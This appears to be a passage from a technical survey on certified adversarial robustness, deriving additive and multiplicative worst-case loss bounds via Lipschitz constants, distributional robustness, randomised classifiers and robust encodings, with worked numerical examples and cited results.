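worst-case loss ≤ 0.05 + 1 × 10 × 0.1 = 1.05

If K = 10 limited each logit separately, a gap could shrink by 2, and the bound would be 2.05.

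The bound of 1.05 corresponds to a probability of 0.35 for the correct class, which is much too pessimistic here. With two classes, a loss of 0.05 means a gap of 2.97, and reducing the gap to 1.97 raises the loss only to 0.13. If the loss starts at 5, the same reduction raises it by almost the full 1, to just under 6. The additive bound is calculated as if every input were on the steep part of the loss curve, while a multiplicative bound can be tighter when the starting loss is low.

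### Local constants and average gradients

A local constant gives a sharper bound. Let Λ(x) be the largest slope of the loss, per unit of distance, anywhere within distance r of x. (For this step, assume that the ball has no holes, so that a straight path leads from x to x′.) Then

worst-case loss ≤ ordinary loss + r · E[Λ(x)]

This replaces the steepest slope anywhere by the average of the steepest slopes near the data.

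In *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) use the size of the loss gradient at x itself, which a program can compute in one step. If R is the average of this size, they prove that an adversary with budget ε can raise the average loss by at most Rε plus a remainder of order ε². The remainder vanishes quickly as ε shrinks, but it may matter for a fixed ε.

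The two-class example shows the difference. The input has a loss of 0.05, and the adversary can shrink its gap by 1.

| Slope used | Slope per unit of gap | Resulting figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the original input | 0.049 | 0.099 |
| Largest within the adversary's reach | 0.122 | 0.172 |
| Largest anywhere | 1 | 1.05 |

The true maximum is 0.130. The local and global constants both give valid bounds, but the gradient at the original input gives a figure that is too low.

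Gradients are still useful for comparing models. Finlay and colleagues trained 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10, all with about 4% error on the original images. The largest loss gradient on any test image was 85.2 for an undefended network and 9.2 for a network trained with adversarial examples, a penalty on the largest gradient, and an extra layer that limits the logits. Attacks at an L₂ distance of 0.1 raised the undefended network's error rate to 54% and the defended network's to 12%. The loss may be steeper between the test images, so these gradients are not certificates.

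### Products of constants

If a generator produces S(x), as in Wong and Kolter's work, the adversary moves a latent vector z within a ball of radius ε. The loss is then a function of z that passes through the generator and the model. Composing functions multiplies their Lipschitz constants at most. If the generator is K_g-Lipschitz from z to pixels and the model is K_f-Lipschitz from pixels to scores, then

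ℓ(f(g(z, x)), y) ≤ ℓ(f(g(0, x)), y) + L · K_f · K_g · ε

For example, let L = √2, K_f = 1, K_g = 0.5 and ε = 2.7. The loss can rise by at most 1.91.

The bound measures the increase in loss from the loss at g(0, x), the image at the centre of the latent ball. A decoder rarely reproduces its input exactly, so to compare with the ordinary loss at x we have to add L · K_f · ‖g(0, x) − x‖, which may be large for a generator that produces blurry images.

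*Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues, 2018) describes this multiplication as a change of radius. A map with Lipschitz constant K sends a ball of radius r into a ball of radius K · r. The product can be very loose because the pixel ball of radius K_g · ε contains many images that the generator can't produce. For example, if the generator only rotates images and the model's scores don't change under rotation, the loss does not depend on z, yet K_f and K_g may both be large. A direct bound on the slope of the whole composition is preferable when one is available.

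The same slack arises when the constants of a network's layers are multiplied together. Suppose one layer multiplies two values by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together the layers leave every input unchanged and have a constant of 1. Finlay and colleagues found that the product of layer constants was at least 10¹² for every network they considered, and as much as 10²³. The largest slope they measured for the undefended 34-layer network was 13.7. That network's true constant lies between the measured slope and the product, which is too large to be a useful bound.

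Training can prevent this growth. Cisse and colleagues keep the rows of each weight matrix close to perpendicular to one another and close to length 1, which holds the layer's constant near 1. Their network also takes a weighted average of signals where other networks would add them. Brau and colleagues report that building networks entirely from layers with a constant of at most 1 is now by far the most common design. They also warn that the power method, a common way to estimate a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below. Stopping it early makes K too small and the guarantee invalid.

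### The bound for errors

For errors, the margin takes the place of the loss. As with norm balls, a correct prediction stays correct if its margin is larger than the most it can shrink, which is Kr when K limits every logit gap. Therefore

worst-case error ≤ share of inputs with margin at most Kr

This share includes inputs that the model already misclassifies, because their margin is zero or less. In the worked example, Kr = 1, so if the model misclassifies 4% of inputs and another 11% have a margin between 0 and 1, the worst-case error is at most 15%.

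A large margin guarantees robustness only if K is known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. A standard network has a margin of 10.2, which disappears after an L₂ change of about 0.07. The other network has K = 1, so a margin of only 0.34 guarantees that its prediction stays the same for any change up to about 0.24 (0.34 is 0.24 times √2, since the distance is Euclidean).

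### Moving the whole distribution

The worst-case loss assumes that the adversary can move every input by up to the same distance r. Distributional robustness instead limits the average distance moved across the whole distribution. The 1-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that inputs must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. An adversary with budget ε may choose any distribution within 1-Wasserstein distance ε of the original, and the distributionally robust risk is the largest average loss the adversary can cause this way.

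Suppose a model classifies 100 inputs correctly, and each is 0.5 away from the nearest input that the model gets wrong. If the adversary can move each input by at most r = 0.1, it can't cause any errors. If only the average distance is limited to 0.1, the adversary can move the inputs by a total of 10. That is enough to move 20 inputs by 0.5 each and leave the other 80 alone, which raises the error rate from 0 to 20%.

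A family of Wasserstein distances lies between these two cases. The p-Wasserstein distance replaces the average distance with the p-th root of the average of dᵖ, which gives long moves more weight as p grows. At p = ∞ only the longest move counts. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) shows that the robust risk at p = ∞ is the ordinary pointwise worst-case loss, apart from a technicality about inputs on the edge of the ball. Smaller values of p allow the adversary more changes, so the risk is at least as high. Cranko and colleagues had already proved the part that matters most for defenders, that a bound on the distributional risk also bounds the worst-case loss.

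If the loss has Lipschitz constant Λ in d, the additive bound holds for every p:

robust risk ≤ ordinary loss + Λε

Moving an input by t raises its loss by at most Λt. For p = 1, moves that average ε therefore raise the average loss by at most Λε, however the adversary divides them among the inputs. The bound thus holds even against a stronger adversary than the one in the definition of worst-case loss. This is one reason it may be loose for the weaker adversary, although it is tight for linear models.

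### Losses that are not Lipschitz

Chu replaces the constant by a curve. Let Δ(t) be the largest increase in loss that the adversary can cause by moving any one of the data points by up to t. Now draw the lowest concave curve C that never falls below Δ. (A concave curve is one that bends downwards or stays straight, so the line between any two of its points never rises above it.) For p = 1, the concave certificate is

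robust risk ≤ ordinary loss + C(ε)

The proof relies on C being concave. Suppose the adversary leaves half of the inputs alone and moves each of the others by 0.2, so the average move is 0.1. The average loss rises by at most half of C(0) plus half of C(0.2). By concavity, this is at most C(0.1). The same argument covers every other way of dividing the budget.

The certificate applies to the 100 inputs above, even though 0-1 loss has no Lipschitz constant. Δ is 0 for moves shorter than 0.5 and 1 for longer ones. The lowest concave curve above this step rises in a straight line from 0, reaches 1 at a distance of 0.5, and then stays flat. At 0.1 its height is 0.2, so the certificate exactly matches the 20% that the adversary achieves. But Δ is a maximum over the data, so a single input at a distance of 0.01 from an error would raise the limit to 100% and make the certificate useless.

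Another example is a regression loss equal to the square root of the prediction error. Its slope is infinite at zero, so it has no Lipschitz constant, but if the prediction moves by at most 0.01, the loss can rise by at most 0.1. The squared error is nearly flat at zero but gets steeper without limit. With p = 1, an adversary can move a fraction ε/t of the inputs by a distance t. This adds roughly (ε/t) · t² = εt to the average loss of a linear model, which grows without limit as t does. Chu proves that for such models, when the loss is the error to the power α, the risk at any finite p is infinite if p is below α and finite otherwise. The pointwise worst-case loss is finite in every case.

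Computing C exactly for a deep network is usually impossible, so Chu derives a simpler concave curve for each type of layer and combines the curves. For a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, an input change of 8 can change the output by at most 0.96, while the Lipschitz bound is 2. For an input change of 1, the output can change by at most 0.245, and the Lipschitz bound is 0.25. The curve therefore improves on the Lipschitz bound mostly for large changes. For linear layers, ReLU and cross-entropy, the curve is the Lipschitz constant times the distance, so a network made only of these gets no tighter bound.

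### Perturbation sets that nobody trained for

A defender may train against one perturbation set and then face a larger one. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, bound the extra loss. They split a model into a feature extractor h and a classifier on top, and define the variation of h over a perturbation set N as

V(h, N) = E[max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂]

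Let S be the training set of perturbations and T the larger set that the adversary uses. If the loss is ρ-Lipschitz and the top classifier is σ-Lipschitz, then

worst-case loss over T ≤ worst-case loss over S + ρσ · V(h, T)

This holds because x and the most damaging member of T(x) both belong to T(x), so their features differ by at most the variation within T(x). The loss at x is also no higher than the worst loss in S(x). If S(x) contains only x, the result becomes a bound on the robustness gap, with the actual spread of the features in place of Kr.

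The defender doesn't know T, however, and so can't compute V(h, T). An expansion function s links it to something the defender can measure. It must satisfy

V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

for every feature extractor in the class under consideration. It must also increase with its argument, never fall below it, and approach 0 as the argument does. When such a function exists, reducing the variation over S also lowers the limit for T.

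An expansion function often does not exist. If S(x) contains only x, then V(h, S) is always 0, while V(h, T) can be anything. The same problem arises when S is a pixel ball, T is a set of rotations, and the class contains every possible network. A network could give constant features inside the ball around each image and quite different ones for rotated images, which lie far outside it, so its variation would be 0 over S and large over T. Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function exists between L_p balls if the features are linear and the extractor is not much more sensitive in some directions than in others. A linear map that is nearly flat in a small ball is nearly flat everywhere, which is not true of neural networks in general.

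For networks, the variation of 315 saved models was measured for each training set, and a straight line was drawn through the origin, as low as possible without any point lying above it.

| Training set | Larger set | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L∞, 8/255 | L∞, 16/255 | 1.72 |
| L∞, 8/255 | Same ball plus L₂, 0.5 | 1.00 |
| L₂, 0.5 | L₂, 1 | 1.14 |
| L₂, 0.5 | Same ball plus L∞, 8/255 | 16.12 |

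The last slope is large because the L∞ ball extends much farther in L₂ distance. These lines describe only the models that Dai and colleagues trained, so another network might not stay below them. None of the four perturbation sets is semantic.

Penalizing variation during training helped against a semantic set. The table gives the accuracy of 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10. In the last column, the adversary could use either the training ball or the smooth displacements of Xiao and colleagues.

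| Training | Original images | Training ball | With displacements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L₂ ball | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% |
| L₂ ball, variation penalty | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% |
| L∞ ball | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% |
| L∞ ball, variation penalty | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% |

In training on the perceptual ball of Laidlaw and colleagues, the penalty also raised accuracy under their strongest attack from 9.8% to 30.8%, without reducing accuracy on the original images. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose and a poor predictor of the loss under an unforeseen attack, so the results support the training method more than the bound.

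### Attention has no global Lipschitz constant

All of this assumes that K exists. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, rely on self-attention, which replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all tokens' vectors, using weights from a softmax over dot products between tokens. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant in any L_p norm with p ≥ 1 if the inputs can be arbitrarily large.

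Their proof is easy to follow when each token is a single number. Suppose token i attends to token j with a weight proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ). If xᵢ = 0, all N weights are equal and the output is the plain average. The slope of the output in xᵢ at that point is the variance of the tokens plus 1/N. For the three tokens 0, c and −c, this is

2c²/3 + 1/3

The slope is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and about 6,667 for c = 100. With c = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to 57.5. Since c can be arbitrarily large, no finite K holds for every input, and the additive bound is infinite.

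*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a transformer's actual input space is finite, so restricting the analysis to a bounded region loses little in practice. A finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many texts. If the distances between them are non-zero, some pair has the largest ratio of score change to distance, and that ratio is a Lipschitz constant. But this constant can be far too large to use. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds for attention grow with both the length of the sequence and the size of the inputs.

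Normalization layers, which rescale each token's vector, keep the numbers that reach attention within limits, but a small change in their input can cause a large change in their output. They divide by a measure of the vector's size, with a small constant c added to avoid division by zero. Chu gives 1/√c as the Lipschitz constant of this step, which is about 316 for c = 0.00001. The corresponding concave curve is lower and limits the effect of a change of size 1 to about 55 for a vector of 768 numbers.

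A second reply is to use local constants. With c = 100 in the three-token example, the slope is about 6,667 when the first token is 0 but only 0.46 when it is 0.1, because almost all of the attention is then on one token, which makes the variance under the attention weights small. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) develops local bounds that depend on the attention weights. These bounds help only if the whole perturbation set avoids the steep region. If S(x) allows the first token to move from 0.1 back to 0, the local constant must be at least about 6,667.

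The remaining option is to change the network. Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens and use the same weight matrix for both sides of the comparison. This gives attention a finite Lipschitz constant on all inputs, but their bound still grows with the number of tokens N, roughly as log N in the L∞ norm and √N log N in the L₂ norm. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) keeps the dot product but controls the size of the vectors that enter it. The Lipschitz constant of the core attention step is then at most 1 if those vectors have norm 1, and at most 100 if they all have norm 10.

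Image models can also work without attention. *LipNeXt* (2026) mixes information between positions by shifting parts of the image representation, an operation whose Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. It scales to billions of parameters and improves on earlier methods in both ordinary and certified accuracy, including on ImageNet. As of 2026, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider Lipschitz control of attention more useful for stable training than for certification.

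## When worst-case loss is a multiple of ordinary loss

The additive bound allows the adversary the same increase, LKr, whether a model's ordinary loss is 5 or 0.05. A bound of the form

worst-case loss ≤ C × ordinary loss

would be more useful for an accurate model, because any improvement on unperturbed inputs would also tighten the guarantee under attack. It is also a strong claim, since it implies that a model with an ordinary loss of zero has a worst-case loss of zero. Whether it holds depends largely on the loss function.

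### A Lipschitz constant is not enough for errors or hinge loss

Suppose the inputs are numbers, the score is f(x) = x, and the classifier predicts +1 for positive scores and −1 for negative ones. Half of the inputs are at 0.01 with the label +1, and half are at −0.01 with the label −1. The score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the ordinary 0-1 loss is 0. An adversary who can move each input by 0.1 can push all of them across zero, so the worst-case loss is 1, which is larger than any constant multiple of the ordinary loss.

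A smaller constant doesn't help, because the score x/1000 has K = 0.001 and gives the same predictions as x. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing a neural network's logits by its Lipschitz constant produces a network with constant 1 and the same decisions, accuracy and robustness. They also trained a network with a constant of at most 1 on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, and it fitted 99.96% of them, so the constraint on K evidently did not stop it from learning a very complicated boundary.

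von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore call the score's Lipschitz constant "not informative" about a classifier. They use class stability instead, which is the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different prediction. In the example it is 0.01, however we scale the score. But an average can hide vulnerable inputs. If half of the inputs are on the boundary and half are 2 away from it, class stability is 1, and the adversary can still change half of the predictions with a tiny move.

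Hinge loss is max(0, m − y·f(x)), where y is the label, +1 or −1, and m is a required margin. It has no jumps, so it satisfies the additive bound, but it fails the multiplicative one. If m = 1, f(x) = x, and the inputs are 1 and −1 with matching labels, every hinge loss is 0. Moving each input by 0.1 towards zero raises every loss to 0.1. These inputs are far from the decision boundary but at the edge of the region where the loss is zero.

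### The bound for cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is never exactly zero, and it is high near the decision boundary. With two classes, an input whose logit gap is 0.1 has a loss of 0.64. If every input is near the boundary, the model's ordinary loss cannot be low, so the counterexample does not apply to cross-entropy.

To turn this into a bound, suppose the adversary can shrink each gap between the correct logit and a rival by at most Δ = Kr. Let ℓ be the loss before the attack and ℓ′ the loss after it. Since ℓ = log(1 + Σ exp(−gap)), the sum equals e^ℓ − 1. Shrinking the gaps by at most Δ multiplies this sum by at most e^Δ, so

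ℓ′ ≤ log(1 + e^Δ(e^ℓ − 1))

This is never more than the additive bound, ℓ + Δ. It also gives a multiplicative bound, by Bernoulli's inequality, (1 + u)^c ≥ 1 + cu for u ≥ 0 and c ≥ 1. Setting u = e^ℓ − 1 and c = e^Δ gives

ℓ′ ≤ e^Δ · ℓ

So for cross-entropy, C = e^(Kr).

The result also holds for averages. As ℓ grows, the slope of log(1 + e^Δ(e^ℓ − 1)) falls from e^Δ towards 1, so the expression is concave in ℓ. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. We can therefore replace ℓ with the ordinary loss and ℓ′ with the worst-case loss.

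The table compares the three bounds for Δ = 1.

| Ordinary loss | Full expression | Factor e | Additive bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 1.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.130 | 0.136 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.36 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5.996 | 13.6 | 6 |

The second row is the worked example from the previous section, where the additive bound was eight times too high. The full expression is exact there if every input has a loss of 0.05 and the adversary can shrink every gap by the full amount. If instead 1% of the inputs have a loss of 5 and the rest have almost none, the ordinary loss is still 0.05 but the worst-case loss is at most 0.060.

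The factor grows quickly with Δ. At Δ = 5 it is 148, so an ordinary loss of 0.05 gives a bound of 7.4, compared with 5.05 from the additive bound and 2.15 from the full expression. Overestimating K also loosens this bound more than the additive one, because K is in the exponent. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, computed an upper bound on K for a small, normally trained network that was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. If the true Δ is 0.1, the factor is 1.11, but a 40-fold overestimate of K raises it to 55.

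Their training method addresses this by penalizing a large K. Before computing the loss, it adds √2 · c · K to the logit of every wrong class, where c is the L₂ radius to defend and K limits the Euclidean change in the logits. Raising every wrong-class logit by Δ has the same effect on cross-entropy as shrinking its gap from the correct logit by Δ, so the method trains on the full expression above, with Δ = √2 · c · K. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that when c is extremely large, a constant function becomes optimal. Such a function ignores the input, but its K is 0, so it incurs no penalty.

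A small factor does not by itself show that a model is robust. Multiplying or dividing all the logits in the two-class example by 10 changes the factor, but the predictions stay the same, and so do the inputs on which the adversary can change them.

| Logits | Δ | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divided by 10 | 0.1 | 0.556 | 0.600 | 1.08 |
| Original | 1 | 0.050 | 0.130 | 2.6 |
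| Multiplied by 10 | 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 22,000 |

The last model has by far the largest ratio, but both of its losses are negligible. Scaling does matter if it happens before training. Béthune and colleagues trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and varied the temperature τ, which multiplies the logits inside the loss. A higher τ favoured accuracy over robustness. With a well-chosen setting, a small network of this kind reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

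### From cross-entropy to errors

When a model misclassifies an input, some wrong class has a logit at least as high as the correct class's, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2, or about 0.693. The share of inputs on which the adversary can cause an error is therefore at most the average worst-case cross-entropy divided by 0.693. In the example, this limit is 0.130/0.693, or about 19%. The additive bound of 1.05 would give a limit above 100%, which is uninformative.

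A more direct argument improves the figure to 16%. The adversary can cause an error only on an input where some gap is already at most 1, and such an input has a loss of at least log(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.313. If the average loss is 0.05, at most 0.05/0.313 = 16% of the inputs can have a loss that high. This limit is attainable because 16% of the inputs could have a gap of 1 and the rest a very large one.

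A low worst-case cross-entropy thus guarantees a low worst-case error, but minimizing worst-case cross-entropy may not minimize worst-case error. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) cites a proof that no convex loss, including cross-entropy, is adversarially consistent. This means that for some data, a model can get arbitrarily close to the lowest worst-case convex loss without approaching the lowest worst-case error.

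Suppose, for example, that an input is equally likely to have either of two labels, and the adversary can choose between two variants of it. A model favours the first label by a gap of 0.001 on one variant and the second label by the same gap on the other. Its worst-case cross-entropy is 0.6936, almost the minimum of 0.6931, but its worst-case error is 100% because the adversary can always pick the variant that the model gets wrong. A model that always predicts the first label has a worst-case error of 50%. This failure can occur only on data where no model does well, so it does not affect the 16% bound for an accurate model.

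### Smooth losses and the slope near zero

Whether a multiplicative bound exists depends on how steep a loss can be when it is close to zero. The table gives this slope for four losses, along with the largest loss after the adversary shrinks the gap by Δ. The entries for squared hinge loss and exponential loss, e^(−gap), are for two classes.

| Loss function | Steepest slope at loss ℓ | Largest loss after the attack | If ℓ is close to 0 |
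| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hinge | 1 | ℓ + Δ | Δ |
| Squared hinge | 2√ℓ | (√ℓ + Δ)² | Δ² |
| Cross-entropy | 1 − e^(−ℓ) | log(1 + e^Δ(e^ℓ − 1)) | 0 |
| Exponential | ℓ | e^Δ · ℓ | 0 |

The slope of cross-entropy or exponential loss never exceeds the loss itself, so the loss can grow at most exponentially from its starting value. This bound doesn't hold for squared hinge loss, because near zero its slope shrinks more slowly than the loss.

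Squared hinge loss belongs to a broader class for which a mixed bound holds. A loss is H-smooth if its slope changes by at most H per unit of distance. Let s be the size of the slope at the original input. A step of length s/H in the downhill direction reduces the loss to at most ℓ − s²/(2H). If the loss is never negative, this must be at least 0, and so

s ≤ √(2Hℓ)

*Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (2010) proves this inequality with 4H in place of 2H, and uses it to bound how many examples a learner needs. For robustness, consider an adversary who moves the input by at most r. The slope can increase by at most H per unit along the way, so

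ℓ′ ≤ ℓ + sr + Hr²/2 ≤ ℓ + r√(2Hℓ) + Hr²/2 = (√ℓ + r√(H/2))²

Since 2uv ≤ au² + v²/a for any a > 0, this gives

ℓ′ ≤ (1 + a)ℓ + (1 + 1/a)Hr²/2

The right-hand side is linear in ℓ, so the bound also holds for averages. The right-hand side is a multiple of the ordinary loss plus a remainder that shrinks with the square of r.

For example, suppose a linear model's prediction is off by 0.2, so its squared error is 0.04, and the adversary can shift the prediction by Kr = 0.1. The worst-case squared error is then 0.3² = 0.09. Here H = 2K², so Hr²/2 = 0.01. With a = 0.5, the bound is 1.5 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.09, which equals the worst case. With a = 1, it is 0.10. The remainder is unavoidable because the adversary can raise the squared error from 0 to 0.01 even when the original prediction is perfect.

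Many networks are not smooth functions of their input. For example, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so its slope changes suddenly at zero. The argument still works if we apply it to the scores, because the loss then has to be smooth only as a function of the scores. The scores move by at most Kr, so Kr replaces r. Two-class cross-entropy has H = 1/4 as a function of the gap. In the running example, this bound is (√0.05 + √0.125)² = 0.333, between the full expression's 0.130 and the additive bound's 1.05.

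### Randomised classifiers

The 0-1 loss fails because a deterministic classifier switches its answer abruptly. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, study classifiers that draw their answer at random from a distribution m(x) over labels. Adding random noise to the input of an ordinary classifier is a simple way to build one. The loss is the probability of a wrong answer, which changes gradually as the input moves.

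Let R be the ordinary error. Suppose that when the adversary moves the input by at most α, the total variation distance between the two answer distributions is at most ε. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of labels, so

worst-case error ≤ R + ε

For a multiplicative bound, Pinot and colleagues use the Rényi divergence of order β > 1, which depends on the ratios of the probabilities:

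D_β(P, Q) = log(Σ Q(y) · (P(y)/Q(y))^β) / (β − 1)

If this divergence is at most ε for every permitted move, then

worst-case error ≤ (e^ε · R)^((β−1)/β)

The proof uses the known inequality that the probability of any event under P is at most (e^ε times its probability under Q)^((β−1)/β). Applying it to the event "the answer is wrong" gives the bound for one input. The exponent is below 1, so the bound is concave in the error, and Jensen's inequality extends it to the average over inputs.

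For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and an L₂ budget of α, the total variation limit is 2Φ(α/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the Rényi limit is βα²/(2σ²). These limits hold for any classifier, because processing two noisy inputs cannot make their distributions easier to tell apart. The table applies both limits, with the best β in each row.

| Ordinary error R | α/σ | Additive bound | Multiplicative bound |
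| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.5 | 24.7% | 15.0% |
| 5% | 1 | 43.3% | 35.1% |
| 18% | 1 | 56.3% | 69.6% |

The multiplicative bound is better when the ordinary error is low. It also implies that the worst-case error is zero whenever the ordinary error is zero, which was false for deterministic classifiers. In the first counterexample, the inputs are at 0.01 and −0.01. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 makes the classifier wrong 46% of the time before any attack, so the ordinary error now reflects how close the inputs are to the boundary, as cross-entropy does.

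Laplace noise gives a bound that is a constant multiple of R, which the Rényi bound is not because of its exponent. If each coordinate's noise has density proportional to exp(−|z|/b), moving the input by an L₁ distance of α changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(α/b). The probability of a wrong answer therefore grows by at most the same factor, so the worst-case error is at most e^(α/b) · R.

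Pinot and colleagues also derive an additive bound from the Rényi divergence and the entropy of the classifier's answers, which measures how evenly it spreads probability across the labels. On CIFAR-10, they trained 28-layer networks with Gaussian noise on the images, achieving over 82% accuracy on unperturbed images and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against L₂ changes of 0.5. The guarantee uses the better of the two additive bounds.

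Noise on pixels gives little protection against semantic changes that move an image far in L₂ distance. Shifting the half-black, half-white image from earlier by one pixel moves it by 9.8, and with σ = 0.5 the total variation bound is then almost 1. One solution is to randomise the parameter that the adversary controls. If the defence rotates each image by a random angle with a standard deviation of 30 degrees, an adversary's rotation of 15 degrees has α/σ = 0.5, whatever the pixel distance. (This assumes that two successive rotations equal one combined rotation, which blending and cropping make only approximately true.)

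### Contracting the input

Preprocessing the input can also reduce Kr. If the preprocessing has a contraction factor κ, the constants multiply, so K becomes κK and the factor for cross-entropy becomes e^(κKr).

In the running example, κ = 0.5 reduces Δ from 1 to 0.5 and the factor from 2.72 to 1.65. But preprocessing can discard information and raise the ordinary loss. The guaranteed worst-case loss is below 0.130 only if the ordinary loss stays below 0.081.

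Halving every input value fails this test. If the logit gaps are proportional to the input, the typical gap falls from 2.97 to 1.49, the ordinary loss rises to 0.204, and the worst-case loss rises to 0.317. Retraining could restore the ordinary loss by doubling the weights, but that would double K and cancel the contraction.

Useful preprocessing must bring variants of the same input together while keeping inputs with different labels apart. For example, discarding hue and keeping brightness removes the effect of any change that alters only hue. This does little harm when the task is reading digits, but it makes ripe tomatoes much harder to identify.

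### Mapping all variants to one representative

In the extreme case, preprocessing maps every member of S(x) to the same representative, so κ = 0 within S(x). The model then gives them all the same output, so the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss. This holds for every loss function, including 0-1 loss, and for every model, however large its K.

Converting text to lower case does this for an adversary who can change only capitalisation. It also merges "Turkey" with "turkey", which may matter for some tasks.

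But perturbation sets overlap. If u belongs to both S(x) and S(x′), then x and x′ must have the same representative as u. By the same argument, all inputs linked by a chain of overlapping sets must share a representative, as with the synonyms that led from "unhurried" to "tedious". If chains connect all inputs, the only preprocessing with κ = 0 on every set is a constant function.

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, measured the drawbacks of such merging as a defence against typos. In every word of a text, their adversary may insert, delete or replace one letter, or swap two neighbouring letters, but may not change the first or last character. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants. The defence replaces each word with a code before passing the text to BERT. Typos can turn both "at" and "aunt" into "aut", so the two words need the same code if no typo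 is to change a word's code.

One version of the defence takes a vocabulary of 100,000 words and merges all words connected by chains of shared typos. This puts "at" and "about" in the same group, although they share no typo. A second version, agglomerative clustering, starts with every word separate and merges groups only when the gain in stability outweighs the loss of distinctions between common words. Both versions assign a typo to the most frequent word that could have produced it.

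The table gives average accuracy over six language tasks.

| System | Original text | Under a search attack | Exact worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | At most 6.6% |
| BERT with a typo corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | At most 35.3% |
| BERT with all connected words merged | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| BERT with agglomerative clusters | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The encodings leave so few distinct versions of most texts that Jones and colleagues could try them all. They counted the 0.009% of texts with more than 10,000 possible encodings as errors. Merging all connected words gives a smaller gap than agglomerative clustering (2.7 points compared with 4.8) but lower worst-case accuracy. On film reviews, giving more weight to keeping words distinct steadily widened the gap, while worst-case accuracy first rose and then fell.

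A text can have several encodings without being vulnerable. With agglomerative clusters, about 66% of the film reviews had only one encoding across all their variants. This alone guarantees a worst-case error of at most 51%, the 17% ordinary error plus the 34% of reviews with more than one encoding. The exact worst-case error was 19%, because BERT usually gave the same answer for all of a review's encodings.

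Overlap causes no trouble when the permitted changes form an equivalence relation. In another test, the adversary could freely reorder the inner letters of each word. A word's first letter, its inner letters in alphabetical order, and its last letter are the same for every reordering, so together they make a perfect code. With this code, average accuracy was 81.4% both on the original texts and in the worst case. BERT without it scored 86.2% on the original texts and 15.7% under attack. The code therefore removed the gap but lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.8 points, partly because it cannot distinguish pairs like "form" and "from".

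The drop in accuracy varies by task. On film reviews, the reordering code lowered accuracy only from 93.8% to 93.2%, but on MNLI, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 75.9%. Jones and colleagues use remainders to illustrate the problem. An encoding may merge 2 and 6 if the task is to find the remainder after division by 2, but not if the divisor is 3.

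### Feedback loops

Contraction has a different effect in a system that repeatedly updates its own output. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds such a loop to CLIP. In each round, the vectors for the class descriptions adjust how CLIP processes the image, and the resulting image vector then adjusts the class descriptions.

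Let T be the map from one image vector to the next for the original image, and T′ the same map for the perturbed image. If both have a contraction factor q below 1, repeated updates bring each to a single fixed point, z for T and z′ for T′. Suppose that T and T′ never differ by more than η when applied to the same vector. Then

‖z − z′‖ = ‖T(z) − T′(z′)‖ ≤ ‖T(z) − T(z′)‖ + ‖T(z′) − T′(z′)‖ ≤ q‖z − z′‖ + η

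and rearranging gives

‖z − z′‖ ≤ η/(1 − q)

With η = 0.1, the limit is 1.0 for q = 0.9 and 0.2 for q = 0.5. As q approaches 0, the limit approaches 0.1 rather than 0, because the perturbed image enters again in every round. A small q therefore only keeps the perturbation's effects from accumulating, whereas preprocessing with a small κ reduces the perturbation itself. If the class descriptions stay fixed and the logit gaps change by at most K per unit of distance between the image vectors, then Δ = Kη/(1 − q) and the cross-entropy bound applies. In this system the descriptions also change, so K must account for their movement too.

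Liu and colleagues measured a q of about 0.0001 on a texture dataset and found it below 1 in every run. They describe this as local evidence, not a global certificate. The bound also depends on η, which they take to be at most the size of the perturbation times the image encoder's Lipschitz constant. That encoder is a transformer, for which useful constants are hard to obtain.

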